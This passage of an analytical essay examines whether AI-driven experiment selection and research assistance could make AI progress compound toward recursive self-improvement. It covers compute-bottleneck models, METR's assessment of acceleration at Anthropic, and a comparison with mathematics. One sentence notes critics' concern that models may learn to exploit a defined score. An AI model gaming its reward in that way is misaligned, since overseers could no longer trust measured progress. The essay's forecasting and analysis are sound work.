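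LM2LM provides some evidence of this, since its trained proposer made better suggestions on average than the larger model that judged them. But the proposer did worse than that model on the heavily tuned NanoChat recipe, where gains had already become hard to find. For the savings to compound, proposals have to keep improving as the recipe does. TasteVal is more encouraging because, by design, the best possible scores on its tasks are far above what experts reach, and scores are still rising. But they are rising at a steady rate, and compounding would make that rate increase.

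Jaffe and Sherburn also consider a larger loop, in which more capable AI chooses better experiments and those experiments produce more capable AI. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index, so each point makes experimental compute go about 15% further:

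ln 2 / 4.6 ≈ 0.151

They put this rate into the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If AI directs all experiments and no research money goes to people, progress sustains itself whenever the return to researcher quality is above about 0.21. The model's developers estimate that return at 0.15 to 0.3, so the condition holds for most of that range. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, it holds only in the upper half, and it fails across the whole range once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

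All of this assumes that the trend on eight small tasks also applies to research with thousands of chips, and Jaffe and Sherburn call the calculation a naive extrapolation. It still shows that whether progress compounds can depend on how fast taste improves, even though each choice from a fixed pool has a limited benefit.

### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

If AI can supply almost unlimited research labour, a shortage of compute for experiments may still hold progress back. How much depends on how well labour can substitute for compute. One simple model, from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, appears in Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*:

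software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With compute fixed, ten times as much labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast. Returns diminish, but there is no ceiling.

A more pessimistic model measures both inputs relative to today's and combines them as

progress = (½ × labour^*w* + ½ × compute^*w*)^(1/*w*)

With *w* = −0.4 and compute fixed, adding labour can make progress at most 5.7 times as fast. In its analysis of compute bottlenecks, Forethought rejects drawing confident conclusions from models like this, partly because estimates of *w* come from other industries and cover much smaller changes in labour.

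Researchers interviewed by Forethought guessed that 900 times as much thinking would make progress 2 to 20 times as fast. The same increase in labour speeds up progress 42 times in Greenblatt's model and 4.8 times in the pessimistic one. The comparison is rough, but the researchers' guesses fit the pessimistic model better, or something between the two.

Better experiment selection counts as extra compute in both models. A compute multiplier of 2.3 makes progress about 1.45 times as fast in Greenblatt's model, and raises the ceiling from 5.7 to 13 in the pessimistic model. Better selection therefore helps most if the pessimistic model is right about compute.

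#### Evidence from the laboratories

METR examined Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026 and found that the company's models were improving at roughly twice the previous pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

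A doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger increase in research labour, which Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Some progress comes from bigger training runs, so better methods must be arriving two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner, which brings the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Kwa (2026) started from an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff produce and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled their research output. Others at METR, where Kwa works, disagree.

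Tadepalli objects that faster researchers give a company a reason to buy more compute for experiments. Counting that compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, but that doesn't answer the objection, which concerns all the compute used for research. Epoch AI's figures make the objection plausible. They show Anthropic's total compute spending growing fourfold a year, and in Greenblatt's model, quadrupling research compute alone would make progress almost 1.9 times as fast. Anthropic may have avoided a bottleneck largely by paying for more chips.

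*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) confirms that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's investigators found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many experiments Anthropic ran for each improvement, which would show whether it now chooses experiments better.

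In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that the company credited its latest model's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment. However, in an interview that The News International published in November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

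Faster coding could explain much of the acceleration without any improvement in taste. Lambert (*I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, 2026) expects AI to make experiments far easier to run without making the resulting models very different. METR's tests show a similar divide. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) report that models are improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research, and that their progress is getting harder to measure. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

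### Mathematics as an intermediate case

Mathematics has some of the advantages of games and some of the difficulties of research. A computer can check a formal proof step by step, usually with little computation, and a correct proof passes every time. Finding the proof can take a great deal of computation, and no list of legal moves leads to it.

AI has improved very quickly under these conditions. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in 2026 solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel expects the same to happen in AI research, with AI matching the best human researchers in the field within a couple of years at most.

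The argument does not require AI to invent new fields of study. Mathematicians value understanding as well as solved problems, whereas AI laboratories mainly want a recipe that works. Patel therefore thinks that the strengths AI has shown in mathematics, persistence and a wide knowledge of the literature, are worth even more in AI research. Patel's example is the transformer. According to the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, someone could have invented it two years earlier from existing ideas. If so, combining known components can produce a major advance, and the lack of invented methods in TasteVal is a weaker objection than it first appears.

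Critics replied that AI research has no equivalent of a proof checker, since somebody has to define the score and models may learn to exploit it. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers that the loss on held-out text is a direct and easily checked measure of progress in pre-training. Patel also cites a study of public datasets and network designs since 2019, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. The data improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can work on without expertise in other fields.

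Patel is right that a held-out loss is a clear target, and unlike a proof checker, it shows partial progress: a small fall in the loss is informative, while an unfinished proof may give no sign of whether it is close. But how easily agents can learn from outcomes also depends on how much compute each test takes. Checking one proof idea from each of 1,000 agents takes little compute, whereas testing one training recipe from each, at 45 GPU-hours per recipe, takes 45,000 GPU-hours and costs about $640,000.

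Noise also makes a large number of attempts less useful. A correct proof checker will reject all of 10,000 wrong proofs. But if a team tests 10,000 useless changes to a training recipe once each, the best will appear to improve the result by almost four standard deviations of the seed noise. The team then has to do further runs to find out that the change doesn't help.

A theorem holds wherever its assumptions do, but a machine-learning recipe that beats the alternatives on a small model may do worse than them on a large one. In Patel's example, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. Agents that combined known ideas and tested them on small models could have found the transformer early, but they would have needed larger runs to measure how much better it was at scale.

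The comparison with mathematics therefore works best for research with quick and repeatable scores, such as writing GPU kernels or training small models. It works less well where the target itself has to change. 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远* summarises a podcast discussion in which Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, drew this distinction. O'Neill contrasted optimising a measurable goal with the decision to train a network to predict the next token of ordinary text, at a time when DeepMind was pursuing intelligence through games. No score in a search for better game programs would have rewarded that decision.

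Forecasters who accept much of the same evidence disagree about how soon AI could surpass every human expert. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces such AI before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.
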